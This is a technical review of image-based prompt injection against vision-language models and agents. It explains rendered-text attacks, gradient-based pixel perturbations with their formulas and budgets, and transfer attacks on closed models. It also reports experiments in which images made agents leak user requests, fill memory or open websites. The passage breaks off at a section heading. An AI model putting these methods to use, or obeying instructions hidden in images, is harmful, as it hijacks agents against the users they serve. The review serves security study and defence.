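# Imperceptible perturbations and rendered text as image-based prompt injection threats

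## Two ways to put an instruction into an image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. Companies build assistants on these models to read receipts and forms, summarise web pages, and browse and buy on a user's behalf. Many of the images these assistants process come from strangers, who can use an image to hijack the assistant. Research has concentrated on two methods. The attacker either writes an instruction into the image as text, or alters the image's pixels so slightly that people see nothing unusual but the model's output changes.

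### How a model turns a picture into tokens

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a typical vision-language model, which are a vision encoder, a projection module and a language model. The vision encoder is a neural network that converts the picture into a series of visual tokens, each a list of numbers that summarises part of the picture. The encoder and the language model use different numerical spaces, so the projection module maps the visual tokens into the language model's space. The software splits the user's typed request into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then joins the visual and text tokens into a single sequence, from which the language model generates its answer one token at a time.

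According to its documentation, Anthropic divides each image for its Claude models into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels and counts one visual token per block, rounding up at the edges. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image becomes 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* splits the same image into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. A one-sentence request takes up perhaps twenty tokens, so the image makes up most of the sequence.

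Anthropic and OpenAI shrink large images before encoding them. Anthropic resizes any image with an edge longer than 1,568 pixels in its standard tier, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image that drops from 35,344 patches to 2,500 at one of the settings for GPT-5.6. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so the values an attacker writes into the file are not the values that reach the encoder.

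The picture can compete with the request because of the way the language model generates text. Write T for the typed request, V for the image, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer as follows:

P(answer | T, V) = P(y₁ | T, V) × P(y₂ | y₁, T, V) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, T, V) × …

V appears in every factor alongside T, and nothing in the formula gives T priority. Database programmers solved a similar problem by marking user input as data, so that the database never executes it as a command. Language models have no equivalent marker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a language model only predicts the next token, and that developers may therefore never stop prompt injection completely.

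Models can only learn to prioritize the typed request through training, which does teach them this to some extent. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that current models do not automatically obey text in a picture when the user has asked for something else. They suggest that models may get less practice following instructions in images than in typed text, and so may treat writing in a picture as material to report on, but they did not test this directly.

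Pixel changes exploit an earlier stage of the process. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) traces the weakness to the vision encoder. Developers often reuse an encoder already trained on a large image collection, along with a flaw familiar from image classifiers, in which a little carefully chosen noise produces the wrong label. The encoder then passes misleading features to the language model.

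### Instructions from someone other than the user

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in content an assistant reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one demonstration, they put instructions invisible to human visitors on a web page, and these affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also expected attackers to put such instructions in images, and constructed an example.

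*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 attack tasks for a test environment that contains a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. Suppose a customer sends an agent to the shop, where one seller has doctored the photograph of their own product. The seller cannot change the customer's request, the other listings, the design of the site or the agent's code, and the photograph makes up less than 5% of the pixels on the page. In some tasks the seller wants the agent to accept something false, such as the wrong colour or price. In others the seller wants it to put the product in the cart or leave a comment.

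The customer here is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to make a model break its own safety rules. This difference affects how much an experiment can show. Chen and colleagues note that a jailbreaker's image has no competing request to overcome, because the same person supplies the image and the request. The seller's photograph must override whatever the customer asked for.

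### Letters and pixel values

Rendered text is an instruction that the attacker writes into an image as letters, which may be plain, small, faint or distorted. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a version that embeds the text in natural photographs. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's internals, but the model must be able to read text in images.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested how legible rendered text has to be by putting 1,000 harmful prompts into images, in black on white at twelve font sizes, and asking four models to follow them. At 6 pixels the prompts succeeded 0.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 1.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 15% on Mistral-Large-3 and 23.9% on the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B. Success rose steeply up to 10 or 12 pixels and then levelled off. Heavy blur cut the rate on Claude from 18% to 0.7%. Halving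 the contrast had much less effect, lowering Claude's rate to 14.9% and changing the other three models' rates by less than two percentage points. These were jailbreak prompts, and the typed request told the models to follow them, so the results are better evidence of what the models can read than of how often an injection would override a real user's request.

An imperceptible perturbation contains no letters. It is a pixel change that an optimisation procedure computes, with the help of a model's gradients, and that stays small enough for people not to notice. Researchers enforce the smallness with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. If δ stands for the whole set of changes, the rule is

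‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left-hand side means the largest single change anywhere in the image, up or down. Take a budget of 16 on the usual scale from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A pixel with the value 128 may become anything from 112 to 144. A pixel at 250 may fall as far as 234 but can rise only to 255, where the scale ends. Wu and colleagues allowed their seller roughly this much, 16/256.

The rule limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels stores three values per pixel, or 3,145,728 in total, and the attacker may shift every one. Some studies use other limits, such as how many pixels may change. The budget is also only a rough estimate of what people can notice. A shift of 16 is easier to spot in a clear sky than in gravel, though Wu and colleagues call their budget a common standard of imperceptibility.

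The two categories overlap. An instruction written in letters with a pixel value of 144 on a flat grey background of 128 is rendered text, but it also satisfies a perturbation budget of 16. Security researchers have used similar faint text against real products. Computed changes can also be large and obvious. In some tests, Chen and colleagues removed the budget and let the optimiser change pixels by any amount, and Jain and colleagues describe conspicuous patches that an attacker computes once and reuses on many images. CoTTA, a method that Chen and colleagues included in their comparison, combines the two approaches. It renders the instruction as text, then computes a faint perturbation that makes the encoder's output for an ordinary image resemble its output for the rendered text.

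The methods differ in how the instruction gets into the pixels, and whether it is visible is a separate question. This difference matters for detection by optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts written text from an image. If the attacker used a computed pattern instead of letters, there is, in principle, no written instruction for OCR to extract.

### What the attacker can get at

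Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A closed model runs only on its maker's service, so outsiders have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs.

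Black-box access covers two different situations. In one, attackers can query the target as often as they like and learn from the replies. Chen and colleagues worked this way with rendered text. In each of up to 50 rounds, their program wrote 32 candidate wordings, rendered each onto the image, sent them all to the target, scored the replies and built on the best wording. That allows up to 1,600 tries for a single goal.

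Other attackers cannot test their attack on the target. They compute it on a surrogate model, an open-weight model that stands in for the target, and hope for transfer, meaning that the attack also works on a model it was not computed on. Yang and colleagues assume this type of attacker, who optimises the image offline on public models and then submits it. However, their attacker knows the exact wording of the user's prompt, which a seller would have to guess.

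Real systems can mix these situations. One of the agents that Wu and colleagues attacked used an open-weight captioner to describe images in words for a closed model, which made the decisions. The seller had white-box access to the captioner but not to the closed model. Jain and colleagues call such partial access grey-box. Their survey catalogues experiments from 65 studies, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 test several levels. The black-box group includes both attacks that query the target and attacks that rely on surrogates, so the count doesn't show how many would work without first being tried on the target.

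### Three grades of success

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion of success. These criteria differ a good deal, so it helps to sort them into three grades. The lowest is a description shift, in which the model describes the image the way the attacker chose, for instance by calling a blue jacket red. The second is a steered answer, in which the model's reply favors the attacker's goal, for instance by recommending the seller's jacket, but no exact wording is required. The most demanding is an exact action, in which the model emits the precise string or tool call that the attacker chose.

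The last step, getting the model to call a tool, is a large one. Chen and colleagues explain that the model must produce the call in its native format with the right function name and arguments, and a single spelling mistake can make it fail. They also point out that a classifier with K labels has K possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N to the power L possible outputs of length L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a tool call of 30 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible strings, and the attacker wants one of them. This argument makes the difficulty plausible but doesn't prove it, because a model does not choose among strings at random.

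In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, an attack's success rate depended heavily on whether they measured the captions or the agent's actions. When they perturbed the product photo to fool the open-weight captioner, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text, but the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, fulfilled the attacker's goal in only 31% of the tasks. In a second set-up, the closed model wrote its own captions and the perturbation was made using surrogate models. The attacker's text then appeared in 38% of the captions, and the agent fulfilled the attacker's goal in 19% of the tasks.

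Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when two success rates can validly be compared. They write about jailbreaks, but their reasoning also applies to image-based prompt injection. A success rate estimates an underlying quantity, and comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. If a perturbation changed captions more often than a line of text triggered tool calls, it would be a mistake to rank the perturbation higher for that reason, just as it would be to rank two medical treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other.

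Even within a grade, the number of tries matters. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published study that compared the success rate over that many attempts with single-shot results. Rendered text shows a similar jump. On GPT-5.5, Chen and colleagues got the exact tool calls they wanted in 6% of cases with a ready-made wording and in 47% after the rounds of rewriting. Some of that gain must come from better wording and some from the larger number of attempts, but the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

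Steered answers are also harder to score. Software can check for an exact tool call, but deciding whether a reply leans the attacker's way takes judgement. Researchers often use another language model to judge this, and that model makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, where an attack succeeds half the time on each and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%.

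### Which threat is the more realistic?

Wu and colleagues argue that perturbations deserve more attention than text because a perturbed photograph is harder to detect, and a seller who uses one can plausibly deny having done anything. They assumed this and did not test it on people. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) takes rendered text seriously because it works across model families and requires no gradients, so an attacker with only black-box access can use it. The same paper notes that common defences against prompt injection check the typed input but not the pixels, which helps both methods.

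One of these arguments concerns the risk of getting caught, and the other concerns the difficulty of making the attack work at all. Which matters more will depend on the attacker and the target. A seller whose photograph passes through an open-weight captioner can compute a perturbation directly, but a stranger who posts a picture in a chat channel cannot do so if the agent there runs on a closed model. The question is therefore which method is the more realistic threat, to which systems, and from whom.

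## Perturbation experiments with full access to the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the probability of a chosen answer. The first experiments with perturbations against vision-language models assumed this white-box access, and researchers still use it to find out how much control an image can give an attacker. Most of their attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, a method that earlier researchers used to fool image classifiers.

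### Projected gradient descent

The attacker starts by choosing a target, which is the exact text the model should produce, and then needs a measure of how far the model is from producing it. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability. With T for the typed request and V for the image, as before, and t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on for the tokens of the target, the loss is

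L(V) = −log P(t₁ | T, V) − log P(t₂ | t₁, T, V) − log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂, T, V) − …

Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The whole target then has a probability of 0.001 and, with natural logarithms, a loss of 6.9. If the attacker raises all three probabilities to 0.99, the target's probability rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03.

Next, software works backwards through the language model, the projection module and the vision encoder to compute the gradient of the loss. The gradient contains one number for each pixel value, which indicates how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. A positive number means that brightening the pixel would make the target less likely, so the attacker darkens it. A negative number calls for the opposite. The update for the whole image is

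Vₖ₊₁ = clip(Vₖ − α · sign(∇L(Vₖ)))

where Vₖ is the image after k rounds, ∇L(Vₖ) is the gradient and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number in the gradient, turning it into +1 or −1. The clip function takes any value that has strayed outside the perturbation budget, or off the 0 to 255 scale, and returns it to the nearest permitted value. This correction is the "projection" in the method's name. The attacker then computes a fresh gradient for the altered image and repeats the process until the model produces the target or the rounds run out.

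Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, ran 2,000 rounds with a step of 1 and a budget of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. With those settings, a pixel value that starts at 128 may move anywhere between 96 and 160. The gradients in this example are made up:

| Round | Value | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | +0.002 | 127 | 127 |
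| 2 | 127 | +0.0005 | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | 126 | −0.001 | 127 | 127 |
| A later round | 96 | +0.003 | 95 | 96 |

The gradient in round 2 is a quarter of the size of the one in round 1, but the pixel changes by the same amount. In round 3 the direction reverses because the other pixels have also changed, which has shifted the best value for this one. In the last row the pixel has reached the limit of its budget, and clipping cancels the step.

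Changing one pixel value by one level does almost nothing, but the attack uses the gradient to choose a direction for each value so that the small effects add up. Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values, about as many as a 224 × 224 colour image, and changing any of them by one level shifts the loss by 0.00001. If every value moves in the direction that reduces the loss, one round lowers it by 1.5 and makes the target about 4.5 times as likely. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the loss by only 0.004, because its effects mostly cancel out. Real models do not respond this evenly, but the example shows why a computed pattern can have a large effect when equally faint noise has hardly any.

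The loss depends on T, the user's request, which an attacker who plants an image usually cannot see. The standard solution is to collect many plausible requests, add up the loss over all of them, and minimise the total. The same pixels then have to work whatever the user types, so the optimisation takes longer.

### The first experiments, in 2023

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of optimisation to indirect prompt injection. They attacked two small open-weight models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, using a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Their method takes the same signed steps as projected gradient descent but does not limit the size of the perturbation.

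Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated two types of attack. In the first, a doctored image or sound clip made PandaGPT output a phishing message. The second, which they call dialog poisoning, exploits the way a chatbot rereads the conversation before each reply. The doctored input made the model state in its first answer that it would always follow a certain instruction. Because that statement was now part of the conversation, the model followed it in later answers. LLaVA talked like a pirate after a doctored image, and PandaGPT kept mentioning Italy after a doctored sound clip. The user could read the instruction in the first answer, so the attack was not stealthy. The researchers gave worked examples without success rates, which show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

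They had first tried adding the instruction to the image as text, but neither model responded to it. Zhang and colleagues later found that LLaVA and two similar models could not recognise even black letters on a white background. Rendered text therefore did not work against the models these researchers ran locally, which may partly explain why early work on image-based injection concentrated on perturbations.

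*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) studied jailbreaks at about the same time. According to *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023), it limited the size of the pixel changes and tested its images with a range of typed inputs, but it aimed to make a model produce toxic text. Such a test shows how much pixel changes can alter a model's output, but not whether an image can override a user's request.

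Bailey and colleagues were the ones who measured control systematically. They used a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters and tried to make it do several things:

- output one exact sentence that directed the user to a malicious website, with no character wrong
- write a command that emailed the user's own request to the attacker
- comply with harmful requests that its safety training should have made it refuse

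For the exact sentence and the leaked request, they optimised the images over 52,000 everyday typed instructions, and for the jailbreak they used a separate set of harmful requests. Each exact-sentence image took up to 12 hours on one high-end graphics card, and they tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation. The table gives success rates for different perturbation budgets on the 0 to 255 scale.

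| Image or text used | Exact sentence | Leaked request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Budget of 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Budget of 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Budget of 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Budget of 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Budget of 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Budget of 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Optimised typed text | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

Success rises from 0% to 94% when the budget increases from 2 to 4, and even 4 is only a quarter of the budget that Wu and colleagues gave their seller. The leak is the more impressive result, because the model had to copy a request that the attacker had never seen into a correctly formatted command. However, the leak's success rate falls from 80% to 73% when the budget doubles. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the drop probably reflects variation between optimisation runs, and small differences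 in the table mean little.

In another set of tests, the attacker could change only a square patch of the image, but by any amount. A 60 × 60 pixel patch in a fixed position, covering 7% of the image, made the model output the exact sentence 95% of the time but leak the request only 4% of the time. When the position varied at random, the patch had to cover about half the image to produce the sentence reliably.

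The last row of the table comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to find a string of gibberish and adds it to the end of the user's typed request. Bailey and colleagues conclude that images are currently the more effective way to attack these models. Part of the gap comes from their strict criterion, since most replies to the gibberish contained the target sentence but followed it with a few wrong tokens. The comparison also has no bearing on rendered text, because it is between computed pixels and computed gibberish in the typed request, and a stranger who plants an image cannot add anything to what the user types.

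### Steering an answer without replacing it

A user who asks about a photograph and receives an unrelated sentence will notice that something is wrong. A false or slanted answer to the user's question is more useful to many attackers, but it proved harder to produce.

Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to each next token when someone typed that claim as an instruction, then optimised an image until the model gave similar probabilities without the typed instruction. On 20 test questions, the typed instruction succeeded every time. The image succeeded on 85% of the questions when the perturbation was unlimited, on 40% with a budget of 32 and on 10% with a budget of 16. Under the same budgets, images optimised to make the model output an exact sentence succeeded in 99% or 100% of cases.

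This reverses the order one might expect from the three grades of success, in which an exact action is the most demanding. With gradients available, an exact string may be an easier goal than a false belief, because the optimiser can work towards one fixed text, whereas the belief has to appear in different words in every answer.

Zhang and colleagues worked on this harder problem, seeking images that make a model answer the user's question sensibly but with a slant, such as a positive tone, a political bias or an added advertisement. For each of 15 images, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions and a slanted answer to each. They used 40% of these pairs to compute the perturbation and kept the rest for testing. Preparing an image took 1 to 3.5 hours, depending on the model.

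The results varied widely with the model and the slant. Without an attack, 18% of answers from MiniGPT-4, an open-weight model, were positive in tone. The perturbed images raised this to 44%, and a typed instruction to be positive raised it to 61%. On LLaVA, the images raised the share of negative answers only from 3% to 5%. The images made the three models include a chosen web address in 22% to 31% of answers, compared with 1% to 11% for a typed instruction. By the researchers' measures, about 96% of the answers remained relevant to the question and the picture.

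Zhang and colleagues describe their hidden instructions as comparable in effect to typed ones, and sometimes stronger. But these models often ignored typed instructions too, so a hidden instruction could match a typed one while having little effect. LLaVA answered in Spanish only 1% of the time when the researchers typed a request to do so. The images raised that to 21%, a large increase that still left most of the answers in English.

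Making the perturbation less visible also weakened the attack more here than in the exact-sentence experiments. When Zhang and colleagues cut the perturbation budget from 32 to 16, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%.

### Exact text from newer models

The 2025 conference paper *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, returned to making models output exact text and tested four open-weight models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. They report that ordinary projected gradient descent failed to produce precise outputs from LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues had succeeded on a version of LLaVA with a form of the same method, so the failure may be due more to settings than to a basic limit. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack still improves on the older method in two ways.

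One change removes the need for clipping. For each pixel value the program adjusts a hidden number z, which may be anything, and computes the pixel from it:

pixel = lower limit + σ(z) × (upper limit − lower limit), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Because σ always lies between 0 and 1, the pixel stays within its budget. For example, a pixel that starts at 128 with a budget of 8 stays between 120 and 136. Its value is 128 when z is 0, about 134 when z is 2, and approaches 136 as z grows. Unlike clipping, which stops a pixel abruptly at the limit, this formula levels off smoothly, so it suits methods that rely on gradients.

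The other change is momentum. The program averages the gradients from recent rounds, so a single misleading gradient has little effect, and adjusts the step size for each pixel. In tests on Phi-3, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with neither change, 79% with the smooth formula alone, 88% with momentum alone and 96% with both. The average number of rounds fell from 104 to 26.

Wang and colleagues then combined 5 typed requests, 10 images and 10 target texts. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% across models and requests, and averaged just over 90%. An attacker with the weights could thus make these newer models output a chosen text, usually word for word, instead of a description of the picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack gets harder as the target gets longer.

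They also adapted the attack to other goals, but some of those figures need more caution. To measure hijacking, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether a model had done a different task from the one the user requested. In one version, GPT-4o counted 81% of Phi-3's answers as hijacked before the researchers had altered the images. The later figure of about 98% is therefore an increase of only about 17 percentage points.

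Their privacy results, with success rates of 71% to 99% at a budget of 4, have a different problem. In sample outputs from the preprint, *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), all four models give the same biography of a woman in a photograph, word for word. The text probably came from the target the attacker had written, in which case the models revealed nothing the attacker didn't already know. This is much weaker evidence of a privacy risk than the leak Bailey and colleagues produced, although it confirms that the image tightly controlled the output.

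The preprint also includes attacks that waste computing time. The perturbation suppresses the token that ends an answer, so the model keeps writing. In one example, LLaVA's description of a living room grew from 74 tokens to 10,000, and generation time rose from about 4 seconds to 15 minutes.

### Malicious patches on a computer screen

A chatbot that outputs the wrong text can mislead its user, but an agent that operates a computer may run that text as code. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for software that carries out tasks in Windows. The agent takes a screenshot, and a screen parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons, text and pictures on it. Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight vision-language model from Meta, then processes the marked screenshot and writes a few lines of code, which the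 computer runs.

The attacker in this scenario controls only part of the screen, so Aichberger and colleagues confined the perturbation to a patch covering about one-seventh of the screenshot, either in the middle of a desktop wallpaper or in the picture attached to a social media post. Gradients cannot pass through the agent's parser, so they placed the patch where the parser draws no boxes and checked at intervals that this was still true. The agent also resizes each screenshot before passing it to the model, and they replaced this step with an approximation that gradients can pass through.

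The targets were two short programs, a 33-token one that fills up the computer's memory and a 52-token one that opens a pornographic website. The optimisation continued until the model gave every token in the target a probability above 99%.

An attack that meets that threshold can still fail at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The chance of reproducing the entire program could then be as low as 0.99³³, or 72%, for the shorter target and 59% for the longer one. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it reproduces the whole program.

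A patch computed for one user request and one screenshot always worked on that combination. It worked between 31% and 100% of the time with the same screenshot and different requests, but never on different screenshots. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised new patches over every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which took at least 20,000 rounds instead of a few hundred or a few thousand. When both the request and the screenshot were new, these patches worked in 100% of trials at temperature 0 and in 75% to 90% at temperature 1.

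This is strong evidence that an attacker does not need to know the user's request or the exact state of the screen. However, the new screenshots were fairly favourable to the attack, because desktop icons moved but never covered the patch, and the malicious post always came first in the feed. The attack weakened under other changes. With a different screen parser, success at temperature 0 ranged from 40% to 98%. In another test, the researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, so that it had to open a browser and find the site before it saw the patch. On new screenshots, again at temperature 0, the patch succeeded 67% of the time with the shorter program and 42% with the longer one.

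Changing the model had the largest effect. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch for three Llama 3.2 models together, in about 74,000 rounds, and it worked on all three in more than 90% of trials even at temperature 1. When they tried it on a fourth model from the same family, which they had left out of the optimisation, it made the target output slightly more likely but did not reliably hijack the agent.

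### Where an attacker would have this access

These experiments show that someone who knows exactly which model will process an image can control the output almost completely, at least for a short, fixed text. They do not show that a real attacker would have the weights, know how the system preprocesses the image, or be able to anticipate the prompt.

The prompt is the attacker's smallest obstacle. Bailey and colleagues' images worked on a thousand instructions they had not been optimised for, and the patches against Windows agents worked on new tasks. But companies add their own instructions to what the user types, and Aichberger and colleagues used their agent's standard instructions throughout. Their results are therefore better evidence that an attack can work with unknown user requests than with unknown developer instructions.

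Image processing can weaken the effect of a perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues saved their perturbed images as JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail to make files smaller, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 dropped from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for unaltered images. An attacker who expects compression can prepare for it: Zhang and colleagues raised the rate to 52% with a different kind of perturbation, but it was a visible patch. They left a hidden version that survives compression to future work.

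The need for the right weights is the hardest condition to get around. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor transfer between different models limits the practical use of their attack. The failure on the fourth Llama model suggests that a patch can fail even on a close relative of the models it was optimised on. That model had 90 billion parameters, and one of the three models used in the optimisation was an instruction-tuned version of it. If instruction tuning is enough to break a patch, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data might gain some protection by accident. However, this evidence comes from only one patch and one model, and light fine-tuning changes the weights much less than instruction tuning does.

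The full-access condition holds most clearly for products that run an open-weight model unmodified, with the developer's published image-processing code. Examples would be a document-reading service that hosts Qwen2-VL on its own servers, or a computer-use agent built from Llama 3.2 Vision and a public screen parser. Bailey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a significant number of consumer applications relied on open models, but gave no count. An outsider would still have to find out which model and version a product uses, and have a reason to target it.

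A company that keeps its main model closed may still give attackers white-box access to part of its system if it uses a public captioner or image encoder in front of that model. The shopping agent that Wu and colleagues attacked was partly exposed in this way because it had an open-weight captioner.

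## Perturbations carried over from open models to closed ones

The most widely used assistants run on closed models, so attackers have no access to gradients and have to rely on transfer from open-weight surrogates. Transfer attacks improved quickly between 2024 and 2026. The newest ones make current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe a picture as something else in more than half of tests. However, that figure uses a fairly generous definition of success, and a wrong description is a much weaker result than a tool call chosen by the attacker.

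### How a transfer attack works

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical example, FRA-Attack, in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. (MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, is another name for a vision-language model.) The attacker starts with a source image, which people will see, and a target image, which shows what the attacker wants the model to recognize instead. The source might show a duck on a pond, and the target a fire hydrant. The attacker alters the source image, within the perturbation budget, until several surrogate encoders produce nearly the same features for it as for the target image. Features are the lists of numbers that an encoder computes from a picture. The attacker never specifies any output text, and the calculation doesn't use the user's request.

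Yuan and colleagues used three versions of CLIP, a family of open encoders trained on pictures paired with captions, as surrogates. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar features, so pictures with similar content also get similar features. One version divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 patches, another into 196 and the third into 256. The attacker hopes that a pattern that works on all three will also work on the closed model's unknown encoder.

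The core of the loss is

L(δ) = Σⱼ wⱼ × [1 − cos(fⱼ(source + δ), fⱼ(target))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where fⱼ is the j-th encoder, wⱼ is its weight, and cos is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the three encoders have equal weights of 1 and start with similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is then 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.4. If the attack raises all three similarities to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.6. FRA-Attack adds a second term that compares details from individual patches, because one summary of the whole picture leaves a lot out.

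In each round, the software also takes random crops of the picture. Without these crops, the optimiser could find a pattern that works only when the patches fall exactly where these encoders put them. Cropping shifts the patches every time, so the pattern has to suggest a fire hydrant at many positions and sizes.

The attacker then updates the image much as in projected gradient descent, with signed steps, clipping and momentum. FRA-Attack runs for 300 rounds with a step of 1 and a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Removing momentum lowered average success on three closed models from 60% to 38%.

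Finally, the attacker submits the image to the closed model. In the experiments, the researchers asked the model to describe both the altered image and the target image. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

Perturbations transfer to the extent that the surrogates and the closed model respond similarly to the same pixel changes. In the earlier example, each of an image's 150,000 pixel values can shift the loss by 0.00001, so an attacker with the closed model's own gradients can lower the loss by 1.5 in one round. If the attacker instead uses a surrogate whose gradient has the right sign for only 55% of the values, the other 45% push the loss up, and it falls by only (0.55 − 0.45) × 1.5 = 0.15. At 50% agreement, the loss is not expected to fall at all.

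Combining surrogates favours perturbation directions that the models share over those specific to one encoder. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three encoders with one, the attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. They also filter the gradient, on the theory that its model-specific part lies mostly in fine, rapidly varying patterns. The filter multiplies each component by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the smoothest pattern to 1 for the finest. A component with d = 0.5 keeps 35% of its strength, and one with d = 0.9 keeps 3%. Filtering raised the average success rate across six models from 62.8% to 69%.

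Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, prove a related result, that matching patches carefully works better than matching them indiscriminately under certain conditions. One condition is that pulling corresponding patches together on a surrogate also moves the closed model towards the target. They acknowledge that the proof does not show that these conditions hold for any particular closed model, so the case for transfer still rests on experiments.

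### Web agents and jailbreaks in 2024

Wu and colleagues attacked their shopping agent's open-weight captioner using the captioner's own gradients, so the perturbation did not have to transfer to another model. Because GPT-4o received the false caption as ordinary text, the result provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o itself misreads perturbed images.

Their other attack did depend on transfer from several CLIP models, on which they optimised the photograph jointly. It changed 38% of captions, compared with 92% in the captioner attack, but the agent was no less likely to act on a caption once it had changed. The agent did so in 19% of tasks, which is half of 38%, compared with 31% in the captioner attack, which is about a third of 92%. These ratios are rough, since the photographs that transferred may have belonged to easier tasks.

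Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) had less success with transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Using more than 40 models, they optimised jailbreak images on one open-weight model or several at once and tested them on others. The images worked on the models used in the optimisation but almost never on others, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. They transferred partially between near-copies, such as two checkpoints from one model's training. Optimising on a larger group of models that closely resembled the target also improved transfer.

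This failure is compatible with the successes below because the attacks optimise different things. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised for the text that the whole model produced. If sharing an encoder was not enough for transfer, their images probably exploited the way a particular model turned visual features into words. An attack that only matches features relies on what the picture appears to show, which is more widely shared across models. Aichberger and colleagues also optimised for exact output text when they computed a patch on three Llama models, and the patch failed on a fourth model from the same family.

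### Changed descriptions on the closed models of 2026

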